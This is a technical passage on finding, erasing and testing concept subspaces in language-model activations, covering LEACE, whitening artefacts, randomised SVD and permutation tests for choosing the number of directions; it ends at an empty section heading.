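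Indirect evidence from language models supports using the plain difference of means to change concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* added differences of means to activations to change a model's behaviour. This worked better for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were clearly separated along the difference of means. The difference of means is also more stable than probe weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and compared the two least similar versions. For the probe weights, the median cosine was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means.

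### Removing a concept

Removing the best reading direction doesn't remove the concept. If we project (1, 2) out of the two-coordinate example, the group means still differ along the remaining direction, and a new classifier would be about 90% accurate.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that removing a concept, so that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, is achieved exactly when all the group centroids are equal, or equivalently when the activations' cross-covariance with the labels is zero. Equal centroids are sufficient because replacing each activation with its group's centroid can't increase a linear predictor's average convex loss. If the centroids are all equal, the predictor gives the same output for every example after this replacement, so the original predictor can't do better than a constant guess.

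It follows that a linear edit removes the concept, in this sense, if and only if it sends every centroid difference to zero. Projecting out the full centroid subspace does that, but so do other edits, and LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least on average:

x → x − A⁻¹PA(x − μ)

Here A = S^(−1/2), and P projects onto the span of the whitened cross-covariance. The edit whitens the activation, finds the part that correlates with the labels, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from the original activation. In the two-coordinate example, the plain projection maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂), while LEACE maps it to (−2x₂, x₂). LEACE replaces x₁ with its best linear prediction from x₂, so it keeps the part of x₁ unrelated to the groups. The average squared change is 2.67 for LEACE and 3.27 for the plain projection.

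The difference can matter a lot in a large model. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models and measured how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better:

| Edit | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.57 |
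| Plain cross-covariance removal | 3.24 | 4.17 |
| Guessing from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

Both methods meet the same guarantee, so the plain one presumably does more damage because it removes more of the other information. Some of the extra damage might also come from the mean, which LEACE restores and the plain method doesn't. An experimenter who used only the plain method would have overestimated how much these models rely on parts of speech.

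Erasing a concept overall doesn't necessarily erase it within subgroups. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that when two binary labels are associated, any linear edit that makes one label unreadable both overall and within each value of the second also destroys the linear signal for the second. They tested LEACE on 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, and the erased attribute stayed readable within subgroups in all four vision models. In arithmetic, LEACE could make the carry unreadable over all problems but leave it readable among problems whose first digit is 7.

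### What each estimator leaves behind

Naowarat and colleagues compared all five estimators using four measures. Retention is how accurately a classifier can read the concept inside its subspace, and leakage is how accurately a classifier can read it outside. Purity is the error rate for a second concept inside the subspace, and interference is the error rate for that second concept outside it. A good subspace has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference.

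They applied these measures to BERT's representations of short biographies, labelled with two genders and 28 professions. For gender, logistic regression and LEACE both had 99.3% retention, but leakage was 98.7% for logistic regression and 58.6% for LEACE. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5%. So removing the probe's direction left gender almost perfectly readable, as in the two-coordinate example. For the profession subspace, with gender as the second concept, the results were:

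| Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.7% | 63.8% | 13.5% | 0.8% |
| LDA | 76.0% | 63.0% | 26.6% | 0.8% |
| Cross-covariance SVD | 72.0% | 30.0% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| LEACE | 76.0% | 30.0% | 26.6% | 15.1% |
| Best possible | 74.7% | 30.0% | 46.5% | 0.9% |

The probes can slightly exceed the "best possible" retention because that figure comes from a classifier on the full activations, and a classifier with fewer inputs may generalise better.

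LEACE matches LDA on retention and purity, and matches the cross-covariance on leakage and interference. This follows algebraically, because the part LEACE subtracts depends only on LDA's readings, and the part it leaves has the same information as the plain projection's remainder. LEACE's advantage over plain removal is that it changes the activations less. This matters when the edited activation goes back into the model, but the two methods are equivalent for a new classifier trained on the remainder.

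A purity of 0.8% means that a classifier could predict gender from the plain profession subspace with over 99% accuracy. This is probably because professions have different shares of women, so their centroids also differ by gender, just as the carry's centroids differ by digit. Whitening reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. Erasing professions with either method also raises the error rate for gender from 0.9% to about 15%.

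Naowarat and colleagues used three separate sets of data to estimate the subspace, train the classifiers and test them. The separation matters because LEACE guarantees equal centroids only on the data used to fit it. In the speech model HuBERT, LEACE's leakage was 29.6% for speech sounds, where guessing the most common sound gives 7.8%. Speaker leakage was 54.4%, against 2.7% for guessing, but the subspace was estimated from 40 speakers and the test used 40 others. When the classifiers' training data were also used to estimate the subspace, speaker leakage fell to the level of guessing.

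More data only partly reduced leakage. With 1,172 speakers and a 40-dimensional subspace, it was still 39.7%. Enlarging the subspace to 500 dimensions cut leakage to 6.9%, but the error rate for identifying speech sounds from the speaker subspace fell from 89% to 30%, so the subspace now contained much more than speaker information. Digits are an easier case because the ten values are the same in every dataset, but leakage is still worth measuring on problems not used to fit the subspace.

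### A cross-covariance subspace in a language model

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, used the plain cross-covariance to study how a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts with 12 solved examples of one of 34 relations, such as country to capital, followed by a new query. They computed the cross-covariance between the final token's activation at layer 30 and a matrix of targets, took its SVD, and kept the fewest directions whose squared singular values made up 98% of the total. This left 68 to 73 of the 4,096 directions.

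The test of the subspace used corrupted prompts, for example with shuffled answers, and replaced part of the model's activation with the same part from a clean prompt with the same query. Accuracy was 40.0% with the corrupted prompt and 66.0% with the clean one. Copying only the part inside a 73-dimensional subspace raised accuracy to 60.5%, recovering 78.8% of the gap, while copying only the remaining 4,023 dimensions recovered none of it. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 45-dimensional subspace recovered 83.7% of the gap.

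They also tried to switch the relation, for example from a country's capital to its language, by copying from a prompt about the other relation. The model gave the other relation's answer 58.8% of the time. The rate was 2.3% with a random subspace of the same rank, 3.3% with one estimated from an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no intervention.

This is good evidence that a plain estimator can find directions that strongly affect a model's output, but weaker evidence that those directions represent the relation itself. Centred one-hot labels for 34 relations would give at most 33 directions, so the targets must have contained more than the relation. Layer 30 is also close to the output of a 32-layer model, so the copied activation may already contain the answer. In Yan's addition experiment, the correct sum first ranked highest at layer 30 more often than at any other layer.

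The rest of the space also contributes to accuracy. Tang and colleagues took a prompt with no examples and added the activation change that examples produce. With one example, adding only the part of the change outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy, and adding the part inside gave 51%. With twelve examples, the figures were 58% and about 66%.

Tang and colleagues describe their subspace as equivalent to the leading directions of a linear probe's weights. A least-squares probe multiplies the cross-covariance by S⁻¹, so the two subspaces are the same if the activations have the same variance in every direction. Otherwise, they can differ as much as (1, 0) and (1, 2) do in the two-coordinate example.

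### Why whitened angles can mislead

Some researchers use whitening both to find concepts and to study how they are arranged. Park, Choe and Veitch measure angles between concepts after whitening with the covariance of the unembedding vectors. Follow-up work found that in these coordinates a category such as "animal" is perpendicular to the distinctions within it, such as mammals versus other animals. It also found that sibling categories form simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional versions).

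In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues object that whitening produces such patterns almost regardless of the concepts. They repeated the analysis with emotions and found that words for joy were roughly perpendicular to the sadness direction, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. They also made up categories from unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found the same right angles and simplices. The patterns appeared even with random, untrained unembedding vectors.

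This is partly because random directions in a d-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular when d is large, with a typical cosine of about 1/√d. Whitening pushes vectors further apart, and can make them all exactly perpendicular if there are no more vectors than dimensions. Real vocabularies have more tokens than dimensions, so the effect is only approximate, but Golechha and colleagues argue that it is strong enough to account for most of the published results.

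The same thing can happen to digits. Suppose we whiten GPT-J's 2,751 multiplication activations with their own total covariance, ignoring the directions with no variance. Because there are fewer activations than dimensions, all of them normally end up exactly the same distance apart. The squared distance between the centroids of digits v and w is then

N/Nᵥ + N/N_w

which depends only on how many problems each digit has. If the model had arranged the digits around a circle, with 9 next to 0, the circle would be gone. Whitening ten centroids with their own covariance has the same effect however many problems there are.

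The objection doesn't count against using whitening to read or remove a concept, because accuracy on new data can test whether it works. For claims about angles and distances, the unwhitened centroids are a safer starting point. If whitening is necessary, repeating the analysis with shuffled labels and made-up categories can show how much of a pattern would appear even when the labels are meaningless.

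## Computing the decomposition, exactly or with randomised SVD

Every estimator with a closed formula ends in an SVD. An exact SVD of an m × n matrix takes a number of multiplications proportional to mn times the smaller of m and n. That is about 400,000 for a digit, whose centroid matrix has 10 rows and 4,096 columns, and about 80 million for a sum with 141 usable values. A laptop can do either in under a second, so there is no reason to approximate the SVD.

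Randomised SVD approximates only the leading directions, and is worth considering when the matrix has thousands of rows. For example, unlabelled PCA uses the full activation matrix, and Kumar and colleagues compute the leading 500 components of the residuals, the parts of the activations outside a concept subspace. A concept with many values can also produce a large matrix. If the concept were the identity of the previous token, there could be over 100,000 centroids.

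### The algorithm

Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, describe the algorithm that the main software libraries use. Let X be the matrix of centred activations, here with 10,000 rows and 4,096 columns, and let uⱼ and vⱼ be its left and right singular vectors. Draw a vector ω of 4,096 independent standard normal numbers and multiply:

Xω = σ₁(v₁·ω)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·ω)u₂ + …

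Each vⱼ·ω is also a standard normal number, so the product tends to lean towards the directions with the largest singular values. Several such products together nearly span the leading directions. To find k of them:

1. Draw a matrix Ω of standard normal numbers, with 4,096 rows and k + p columns, where p is a small number of extras.
2. Multiply to get Y = XΩ, which has 10,000 rows and k + p columns.
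3. Orthonormalise the columns of Y. Call the result Q (unrelated to the Q of the centroid SVD).
4. Project X onto these columns to get L = QᵀX, which has only k + p rows.
5. Compute the exact SVD of the small matrix, L = ŨΣVᵀ.
6. Map back with U = QŨ, and keep the first k singular values and vectors.

This works because Q nearly spans the leading left singular vectors, so X ≈ QQᵀX = QL = (QŨ)ΣVᵀ. The columns of V are already directions in activation space, so step 6 is needed only to find where each example lies along them.

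Only the choice of Ω is random, and the rest is ordinary linear algebra. *Randomized Matrix Decompositions using R* (2016) describes the same two stages and notes that the randomness is harmless if the matrix has some low-rank structure.

Halko and colleagues call the p extra columns oversampling and report that 5 or 10 of them often give excellent results. If X had rank exactly k, then k random vectors would be enough. In real data, the smaller singular values push each product slightly off the leading subspace, and the extra products compensate for this.

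For example, suppose a matrix has only two non-zero singular values, 1 and 0.9, and we want v₁. If we use one random vector and its components along v₁ and v₂ happen to be equal, the estimate is 39° off. With a second random vector, the estimate is exact, because the two products span the whole plane and the SVD in step 5 separates the two directions.

### The error bound and power iterations

Let ‖·‖ be the largest singular value of a matrix. No approximation of rank k can have an error ‖X − approximation‖ smaller than σₖ₊₁, the first singular value it leaves out. For k and p of at least 2, Halko and colleagues prove that the average error over random draws satisfies

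E‖X − QQᵀX‖ ≤ [1 + 4√(k + p)/(p − 1) · √min(N, d)] σₖ₊₁

With N = 10,000 activations, d = 4,096 coordinates, k = 500 and p = 10, the bracket is about 643. Raising p to 20 lowers it to about 308. The error in a single run is rarely much larger than the average. For p = 10, the chance that the error exceeds a bound about 25 times looser is less than one in a billion.

Errors in practice are usually far below the bound, but a guarantee of 643 times the optimum isn't very reassuring. Power iterations improve it. They replace step 2 with

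Y = (XXᵀ)^q XΩ

which means multiplying alternately by X and Xᵀ. This keeps the singular vectors and raises each singular value to the power 2q + 1. If each singular value is 0.9 times the one before, two power iterations turn that ratio into 0.9⁵ = 0.59. For two directions ten places apart, the ratio falls from 0.35 to 0.005.

The bracket in the bound shrinks to its (2q + 1)th root, so 643 becomes 8.6 for q = 1 and 3.6 for q = 2. Discarding the p extra directions adds at most σₖ₊₁ to the error, and Halko and colleagues find that it often adds less.

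In the example with singular values 1 and 0.9, two power iterations reduce the error of a single random vector only from 39° to 28°, while adding one extra vector eliminates the error. The documentation for *randomized_svd* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, likewise recommends increasing the oversampling before the number of iterations.

These bounds limit the error in approximating the matrix, but a small error doesn't show that the method found the concept. An approximation that captures 99% of the variance of X can miss a concept that accounts for the other 1%, and so can an exact SVD truncated to the same rank.

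An exact SVD also cannot correct sampling errors in the centroids. If noise has tilted a direction, the exact SVD only computes the tilted direction more precisely. Halko and colleagues similarly argue in favour of approximation that high numerical accuracy is wasteful when the data are imprecise.

### Counting the work

The 10,000 × 4,096 activation matrix takes up about 164 MB in 32-bit numbers, so it easily fits in memory. The approximate numbers of multiplications are:

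| Calculation | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Full SVD | 1.7 × 10¹¹, times a constant |
| One product of X with 500 vectors | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Randomised SVD, k = 500, p = 10, q = 0 | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Randomised SVD, k = 500, p = 10, q = 2 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| Randomised SVD, k = 500, p = 10, q = 4 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ |
| Randomised SVD, k = 9, p = 10, q = 7 | 1.2 × 10¹⁰ |

The figures in the randomised rows include only the 2q + 2 products with X or its transpose, not the steps that need less computation. The constant for a full SVD is usually several or more, so the randomised version still needs fewer multiplications in every row, but the reduction is much larger for nine components than for 500.

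A method with fewer multiplications can still take longer, because hardware runs some operations much more efficiently than others. PyTorch, a library for neural networks, provides a randomised SVD called *torch.svd_lowrank*. Its documentation recommends the full SVD for dense matrices, citing ten times higher performance, and suggests the randomised version for huge sparse matrices, which consist mostly of zeros. However, scikit-learn's *PCA* uses the randomised method by default for dense matrices of this size.

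The exact SVD seems the better choice for a single matrix of 10,000 activations, since it usually takes a few minutes at most and avoids several of the problems below. The randomised method makes more sense for an analysis like that of Kumar and colleagues, which covers over a thousand combinations of model, layer and concept.

Randomised SVD also makes sense when the activations don't fit in memory, because moving the data then takes longer than the arithmetic. Standard methods read the matrix a number of times proportional to k, the number of components, whereas the randomised method reads it 2(q + 1) times regardless of k. For q = 2, that is six passes.

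### Avoiding large matrices and working in batches

A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates takes up 67 MB, and one for 16,384 coordinates takes up more than a gigabyte. Randomised SVD only needs its products with vectors, which we can compute from right to left without forming the matrix:

Cv = Xᵀ(Xv)/N

This takes about 82 million multiplications, compared with 1.7 × 10¹¹ to form C. If X isn't centred, subtracting μ·v from every entry of Xv gives the same result without making a centred copy of X. For the within-value covariance, the number to subtract from each example's entry is μᵧ·v, where μᵧ is the centroid for that example's value.

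A similar trick works for projections. To remove a subspace with orthonormal basis B from an activation, compute x − B(Bᵀx). With nine directions, this takes about 74,000 multiplications, while multiplying by the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix I − BBᵀ takes 17 million. For residuals, step 2 of the algorithm becomes

Y = XΩ − (XB)(BᵀΩ)

so the residual matrix never has to exist either.

Centroids are the easiest quantity to compute in batches. The program keeps a running sum and a count for each value, adds each activation to the sum for its value, and can then discard the activation. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as processing all the activations at once. A permutation test, however, needs either the stored activations or a separate set of sums for each shuffle of the labels.

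For randomised SVD, let X_b be the centred activations in one batch. Summing X_bᵀ(X_bΩ) over all batches gives XᵀXΩ, a matrix with 4,096 rows and k + p columns. With k = 500 and p = 10, this matrix takes up about 8 MB, regardless of the number of activations. The experimenter orthonormalises its columns to get a basis W, and can run more power iterations by repeating the process with W in place of Ω.

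A last pass over the data adds up (X_bW)ᵀ(X_bW) into a 510 × 510 matrix. If the columns of E are this matrix's eigenvectors, the columns of WE are the estimated directions, and the eigenvalues divided by N are the variances along them.

If the covariance matrix fits in memory, it is simpler to accumulate the whole matrix in batches and decompose it exactly. A million activations take up 16 GB, but their covariance still takes up only 67 MB.

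### Slowly decaying spectra

The randomised method is less accurate when the singular values decrease slowly, as those of activations often do, for example in Llama 3 8B. If each singular value is 0.999 times the one before, two power iterations only lower that ratio to 0.995. The first few directions may still be accurate, but the last ones will be mixed with directions just beyond the cutoff.

The estimated singular values, those of L, are never larger than the corresponding ones of X. So if they rise noticeably when the experimenter doubles p or adds a power iteration, the first run was not accurate enough.

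The variance that the approximation leaves out is also easy to calculate. It is the total variance minus the sum of the squared singular values kept, divided by N. For the largest error in any single direction, Halko and colleagues suggest drawing r new random vectors and computing

10√(2/π) · max ‖(I − QQᵀ)Xω‖

The true error ‖X − QQᵀX‖ is below this number with probability at least 1 − 10⁻ʳ, so three vectors are enough for a probability of 99.9%. If the estimate is too large, the experimenter can add more columns to Ω. Halko and colleagues suggest starting with 32, then adding 32 more, then 64, and so on.

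### Forgetting to centre

Without mean subtraction, the SVD decomposes C + μμᵀ instead of C. For example, if 4,096 independent coordinates each have mean 1 and variance 1, the first direction points almost exactly along the mean. It appears to explain half of the total variance, although the activations vary no more along it than along any other direction.

One can check for this by projecting the activations onto each direction and averaging the results. The averages should all be zero apart from rounding, but in this example the projections onto the first direction would average about 64, with a standard deviation of only 1. In a centroid matrix for ten digits, the tenth singular value should be zero. If it is clearly positive, someone subtracted the wrong mean or none at all.

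### Low numerical precision

Language models often run in 16-bit formats. One of these, bfloat16, has eight significant binary digits, so between 512 and 1,024 it can represent only every fourth whole number. Some models have coordinates with values near 1,000, where rounding can hide a difference of 1 between two centroids.

PyTorch's *torch.svd* accepts only 32-bit and 64-bit numbers (real or complex), so 16-bit activations need converting first, though this can't restore precision already lost to rounding in the model.

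Running sums can lose precision even in 32 bits. Over 10,000 examples, the sum of squares of a coordinate near 1,000 reaches about 10¹⁰, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1,024 apart. If the variance is 1, the squared deviations from the mean add up to only 10,000, so rounding errors can easily exceed that total. Subtracting an approximate mean first or keeping the sums in 64 bits solves this.

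Power iterations also magnify rounding errors. Halko and colleagues estimate that the calculation loses all directions with singular values below μ^(1/(2q+1)) times the largest, where μ is now the relative precision of the numbers, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32 bits. For q = 2, that threshold is about 4% of the largest singular value. If one coordinate has a standard deviation 100 times that of the others, the other directions have singular values of about 1% of the largest, so the calculation loses them all.

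Orthonormalising the columns after each multiplication prevents this with little extra computation. By default, scikit-learn applies a similar correction only when there are more than two power iterations, so someone who reduces the number to two for speed loses the correction unless they turn it on by hand.

Forming the covariance matrix has a milder version of the same problem. Its eigenvalues are proportional to the squared singular values, so 32-bit rounding can hide directions whose singular values are below about 0.02% of the largest. Strictly, forming the matrix squares the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, though scikit-learn's documentation says it "effectively doubles" it.

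A good check for all the rounding error in the decomposition is to repeat the calculation in 64-bit precision and measure the principal angles between the two subspaces. Detecting rounding error inside the model requires running the model at higher precision on a sample of the problems.

### Near-ties, signs and seeds

If the centroids of ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle, the two leading singular values are equal. Any two perpendicular directions in the circle's plane are then an equally valid pair of singular vectors. According to PyTorch's documentation, different platforms or devices may return different pairs.

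Nearly equal values cause almost the same problem. Suppose the variances along two directions are 1.00 and 0.99, and sampling error adds a covariance of 0.01 between them. The estimated directions then turn by about 32° within their plane. The same error between the first direction and a third direction with variance 0.5 would turn the first by only about 1°. The plane spanned by the first two directions is therefore stable even though the individual vectors are unreliable.

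Comparing subspaces is therefore better than matching the first vector of one run with the first vector of another. If two singular values are nearly equal, keeping or dropping both directions is also safer, because a cutoff between the two values would keep an arbitrary direction in the plane that the directions span.

The sign of each singular vector is also arbitrary, since reversing uⱼ and vⱼ together leaves their product unchanged. scikit-learn's *randomized_svd* fixes the signs by making the entry with the largest absolute value in each left singular vector positive. When the rows are examples, that entry belongs to a single problem, so removing one problem from the dataset can reverse a direction. Comparing absolute cosines or the projection matrices BBᵀ avoids mistaking a reversal for a real change, because neither depends on the signs.

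The random matrix Ω also differs from run to run unless the experimenter sets a seed. A fixed seed makes the result repeatable but not more accurate, so it is worth measuring the principal angles between subspaces from two or three seeds. Large angles suggest that the spectrum decays slowly or that the cutoff falls between nearly equal singular values.

Small angles between subspaces computed with different seeds show only that the algorithm gives a stable answer for this matrix. To estimate the sampling error, the experimenter can split the problems into two halves, compute a subspace from each, and compare them. If the subspaces differ by 0.1° between seeds but 30° between halves, using more problems might reduce the difference between halves, but more power iterations won't.

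### Library defaults

The defaults differ enough that the same data can give different results in different libraries:

| Function | Subtracts the mean | Directions computed | Power iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PCA*, randomised solver | Yes | Number requested + 10 | 4 or 7 |
| *randomized_svd* | No | Number requested + 10 | 4 or 7 |
| *torch.svd_lowrank* | Only if the user supplies it | 6 | 2 |
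| *torch.pca_lowrank* | Yes | 6 | 2 |

The first two functions are from scikit-learn. They use seven power iterations when the number of components requested is less than a tenth of the matrix's smaller dimension, and four otherwise. For the 10,000 × 4,096 matrix, they use seven iterations to compute nine components and four to compute 500.

*PCA* also chooses the solver automatically. With fewer than 1,000 coordinates and more than ten times as many examples as coordinates, it decomposes the covariance matrix. Otherwise, it uses the randomised method if the data matrix is larger than 500 × 500 and the user requests fewer than 80% of the possible components. A user who requests 500 components of the activations therefore gets an approximate answer that can change slightly between runs. Setting the solver to "full" gives an exact answer.

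The two PyTorch functions need more care because they compute six directions by default, and a digit can need nine. Their parameter q sets the total number of directions, not the number of power iterations, and PyTorch's documentation suggests setting it 5 to 10 above the expected rank for large matrices. *torch.pca_lowrank* returns all q directions, including the extra ones, which are usually the least accurate. For a digit, one could set q to 19 and keep the first nine, whereas scikit-learn discards its ten extra directions automatically.

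## Deciding how many directions to keep

Noise makes all nine singular values of a digit's centroid matrix positive, even if the model stores the digit in only two directions or doesn't store it at all. An experimenter therefore needs a rule for telling the directions that encode the digit from those that only reflect noise.

### Random groups also differ

Suppose 300 activations have 4,096 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, and someone splits them at random into ten groups of 30. There is no concept here, so the true between-value covariance is zero. But each group's average is about 11.7 away from the true mean, and the nine squared singular values come out between roughly

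(√4,096 − √9)²/300 ≈ 12 and (√4,096 + √9)²/300 ≈ 15.

The variance along any direction chosen beforehand is only 1.

A plot of these groups would also be misleading. Any two centroids are about 16.5 apart, while the activations in a group have a standard deviation of about 1 along the line between them, so the random groups look perfectly separated. Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, warned biologists about this effect in between-group PCA, which is essentially the centroid SVD. The effect arises when there are fewer groups than variables. The method keeps the few directions in which the averages happen to differ and drops thousands in which the groups overlap. New activations would show that the separation isn't real, because they would all land near the middle of the plot whatever their label.

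With 1,000 examples per value, the nine noise values fall to around 0.4. That is small next to a concept that adds a variance of 4, but it isn't zero. To address this problem, *Overcoming the Spurious Groups Problem in Between-Group PCA* suggests testing whether the groups differ significantly and cross-validating the result.

### Shuffling the labels

Kumar and colleagues use a permutation test. They shuffle the labels among the problems 1,000 times, which keeps the number of problems per value the same but breaks any link between label and activation. After each shuffle they recompute the centroids and the squared singular values. If λⱼ is the j-th squared singular value for the real labels, and τⱼ is the 99th percentile of the j-th value over the shuffles, the number of directions to keep is

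r = the largest q for which λⱼ > τⱼ for every j ≤ q.

The rule stops at the first failure, so r is 0 if the leading direction fails.

Shuffling the labels resembles parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965 for counting the components in a dataset. The common version of parallel analysis shuffles the entries of each column separately, which destroys the correlations between coordinates. Shuffling labels leaves every activation intact, so the cutoffs reflect the correlations and unequal variances of the real data. This suits language models better, because some activation coordinates vary far more than others.

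The unaltered data had 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept. Of these, 155 were not tested because fewer than two of the concept's values had enough problems. Of the 1,465 tested, 20 failed the permutation test and 1,445 kept at least one direction. Chance alone would produce about 15 passes. The median rank was 9, the mean 18.3 and the maximum 199.

Nine is also the most directions possible for a digit. The maximum of 199 probably comes from a joint concept such as "both tens digits and the units carry", which has 200 values in addition problems. If so, the rule often kept every possible direction and did little to narrow the subspace.

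A bias in the rule may be part of the reason. Suppose two of a digit's nine directions are real and seven are noise. The third singular value is then the largest of seven noise values, but the rule compares it with the third largest of nine noise values, which tends to be smaller. Noise can therefore pass considerably more than 1% of the time once real directions have passed.

A large nuisance variable has the opposite effect. In the earlier example of a coordinate with 10,000 times the usual variance, sampling error contributes about 9 to the between-value covariance and the concept contributes only 4, so the large coordinate ranks first. Its cutoff is about 22, because shuffled labels sometimes produce much larger errors. Since 9 is below that cutoff, the rule returns zero directions, even though the concept's own direction, ranked second, would easily have passed.

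Parallel analysis has a related problem that statisticians call shadowing. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proved that, under certain conditions, parallel analysis reliably finds large components but misses smaller ones. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) set out to improve the method, and *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) reports that existing versions are still sensitive to large signals.

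One remedy is to remove each direction that passes, shuffle the labels again, and test the largest remaining singular value against the largest one obtained with shuffled labels. This also corrects the bias towards keeping noise. It doesn't help with a nuisance that never passes, so the experimenter has to rescale or remove that nuisance beforehand.

### What passing the test does not show

With 10,000 problems, the test can detect very small differences. If a label has two equally common values and the activations have 4,096 coordinates, each with variance 1, the cutoff is about 0.43, and noise alone averages 0.41. A label that adds only 0.02, or 0.0005% of the total variance, would reach the cutoff about half the time. Its two centroids would be 0.3 standard deviations apart.

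A concept can also pass the test even if the model doesn't compute it. For example, a model is unlikely to compute the label "the first number ends in 1, 4, 6 or 7". But if it stores the units digit, the average activation for those four digits will almost certainly differ from the average for the other six. Nearly any function of the two numbers can pass in this way, so a pass rate of 99% is about what one would expect if the models represented only the two numbers.

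### Shuffling within matched groups

A stricter test shuffles labels only among examples that agree on another variable. To test the units carry while controlling for the first digit, the experimenter shuffles the carry labels among problems whose first digit is 7, separately among those whose first digit is 8, and so on. The shuffled "carry" group then has the same mix of first digits as the real one. The cutoffs therefore include whatever the first digit contributes to the centroids, and the carry's effect has to exceed that contribution. The second digit can still influence the result, but matching on both digits would leave nothing to shuffle because together they determine the carry.

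In *ParaGeo*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026) used this design on a speech model, GLM-4-Voice. They had the model speak eight sentences in 80 ways, such as with a high pitch or a hesitant tone, and 590 of the 640 recordings were usable. They played each recording back to the model, averaged its internal vectors over the audio, and subtracted the mean for that sentence. An SVD of the remainders gave 16 directions, from which they removed the directions in which the sentences themselves differed.

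A classifier then learned the average position of each speaking style from seven sentences and tried to recognise the styles in the eighth. It got 56 of 590 right, or 9.49%. For comparison, Liu and colleagues shuffled the style labels within each sentence 1,000 times, with a different shuffle for each sentence, since the same shuffle everywhere would merely rename the styles. The shuffled accuracy averaged 1.25%, and its 95th percentile was 2.03%. No shuffle reached the real result, so

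p = (1 + 0)/(1,000 + 1) ≈ 0.001.

The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, which keeps p from ever being zero.

This is good evidence that something about each style recurs across sentences. That something may not be the style as a listener would describe it, because the shuffle holds only the sentence fixed. For example, recordings in a "slow" style also last longer. Liu and colleagues fitted the 16 directions on all eight sentences, so 9.49% isn't an estimate of accuracy on a new sentence. The comparison with shuffled labels is still fair, because both used the same directions.

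### The Marčenko–Pastur edge

Sometimes the question is whether a subspace has left anything out. One way to check is to compare the largest variance outside it with what noise alone would produce. Even if noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, the variances estimated from a finite sample differ. By the Marčenko–Pastur law, a result about large random matrices from 1967, they lie between about

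σ²(1 − √γ)² and σ²(1 + √γ)², where γ = dimensions / examples.

The upper limit is the Marčenko–Pastur edge. An estimated variance clearly above it suggests something other than equal noise.

Kumar and colleagues take the parts of the activations outside the concept subspace and set σ² to their average variance per dimension. For a digit, that leaves 4,087 dimensions. With GPT-J's 8,415 correct additions,

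γ = 4,087/8,415 ≈ 0.49 and edge = σ²(1 + 0.70)² ≈ 2.9σ².

For the 2,751 correct multiplications, γ is about 1.5 and the edge is about 4.9σ². Kumar and colleagues trust the comparison only when γ is below 0.7, so they draw no conclusions from it for multiplication.

For addition, the largest variance outside the subspace averaged 6.0 times the edge in GPT-J, 6.9 times in Pythia and 7.8 times in Llama. The highest ratio was 27. In GPT-J, 6 times the edge is about 17 times the average variance.

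So the activations have a lot of structure outside any one concept's subspace, as expected, since the subspace for one digit isn't supposed to contain the other digits. This isn't a reason to keep more directions, because if the subspace contains all the centroid differences, the average activation outside it is the same for every value of the concept, however much variance is there.

The ratio may also overstate the structure, because noise in a language model is unlikely to be equal in all directions. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in 4,000 dimensions and 50 in the other 87. The average is then about 2 and the edge about 5.9, so noise alone would exceed the edge by a factor of at least 8. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found only 57 to 63 singular values above 0.01 in the activation covariance of a Llama model with 4,096 coordinates. The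 200 prompts used could give at most 199 non-zero values, but the result still suggests that the variance is very uneven.

The edge can also miss real structure. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the law as a reference for noise in activations, notes that a real direction stands out from the noise only above a certain strength. With 10,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions, a concept has to add about 0.64σ² to the variance in its direction. For a two-valued label, about 0.02σ² was enough for the permutation test, so using labels makes the search roughly thirty times as sensitive.

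### Does the subspace preserve distances?

Kumar and colleagues also report that projecting onto the subspace barely changes which problems are close together. They rank all pairs of problems by distance before and after the projection, and the median correlation between the two rankings is 0.99985.

Such close agreement between the rankings is hard to reconcile with a narrow subspace that contains only the concept. The squared distance between two activations is the sum of a part inside the subspace and a part outside it. If the 4,087 dimensions outside are independent and have variance 1, the outside part varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 180. For the rankings to agree this closely, the inside part has to vary nearly 60 times as much. The nine directions would then contain roughly half to three quarters of all the variance. Unequal variances outside the subspace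 would raise that share.

Variance on that scale seems too large to come from a units digit alone. Many subspaces may share one or two directions with very high variance, such as one for the size of the answer, which would also help explain why so many pairs of concepts overlap. In any case, the correlation mostly measures how much variance the subspace contains. A subspace with one high-variance nuisance direction would score just as well, so the result doesn't show that the method kept the right directions. Reporting the share of variance inside each subspace would make the figure easier to interpret.

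### A fixed share of the variance

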